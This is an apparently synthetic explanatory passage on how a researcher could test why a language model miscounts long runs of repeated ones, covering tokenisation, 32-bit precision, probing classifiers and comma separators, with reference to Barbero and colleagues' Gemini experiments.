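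The researcher should next check how the prompts are tokenised. If the tokeniser groups digits in threes, 49 ones end in the token "1" and 50 ones end in "11". The two prompts then wouldn't differ by one repeated token, so the collapse theorem wouldn't apply to them. If a chat format adds tokens after the sequence, the researcher should plot those positions too, because the model begins its answer from the last of them.

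Then the researcher repeats both runs in 32-bit precision. In the example with equal attention, adding a 50th copy changes the head's output by 1/2,550 of the difference between s and v. Near 1, 32-bit numbers are about one eight-millionth apart, so they should easily capture this change. If the model now answers "49" to the first prompt, rounding was part of the cause. If the states separate but both answers are still "50", the wrong answer must have another cause.

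The second outcome seems more likely. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5's counting errors grew rapidly with the length of the sequence, and that 100 was by far its most common answer. They suggest that the model estimates roughly instead of counting. A model that estimates could give the same answer for 49 ones and 50 ones at any numerical precision.

Another of their experiments shows that not every failure on repeated digits comes from lost information. When they asked Gemini for the last digit of a long row of ones followed by a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Adding a hint that the digit wasn't necessarily a 1 helped considerably. The hint doesn't reveal the digit, so the model must still have been able to retrieve it from the sequence.

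To test whether the 32-bit states contain the count, the researcher can word the question in many ways, train a classifier to tell 49 ones from 50, and test it on new wordings. If the classifier succeeds, the next step is to enlarge the difference in the run with 49 ones. A shift from "5" towards "4" would mean that the model can use the difference but that it is normally too small. A shift no larger than the random control's would suggest that the difference is present but unused.

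Adding commas is a less reliable test than running the original prompt in 32 bits, which changes only the precision. Commas kept the states apart in Gemma's copying task, but a comma after every third digit also divides the sequence into groups that are easier to count. Commas also fixed the earlier apple-counting error, where the list had only ten words. A correct count with commas could therefore come from either effect.
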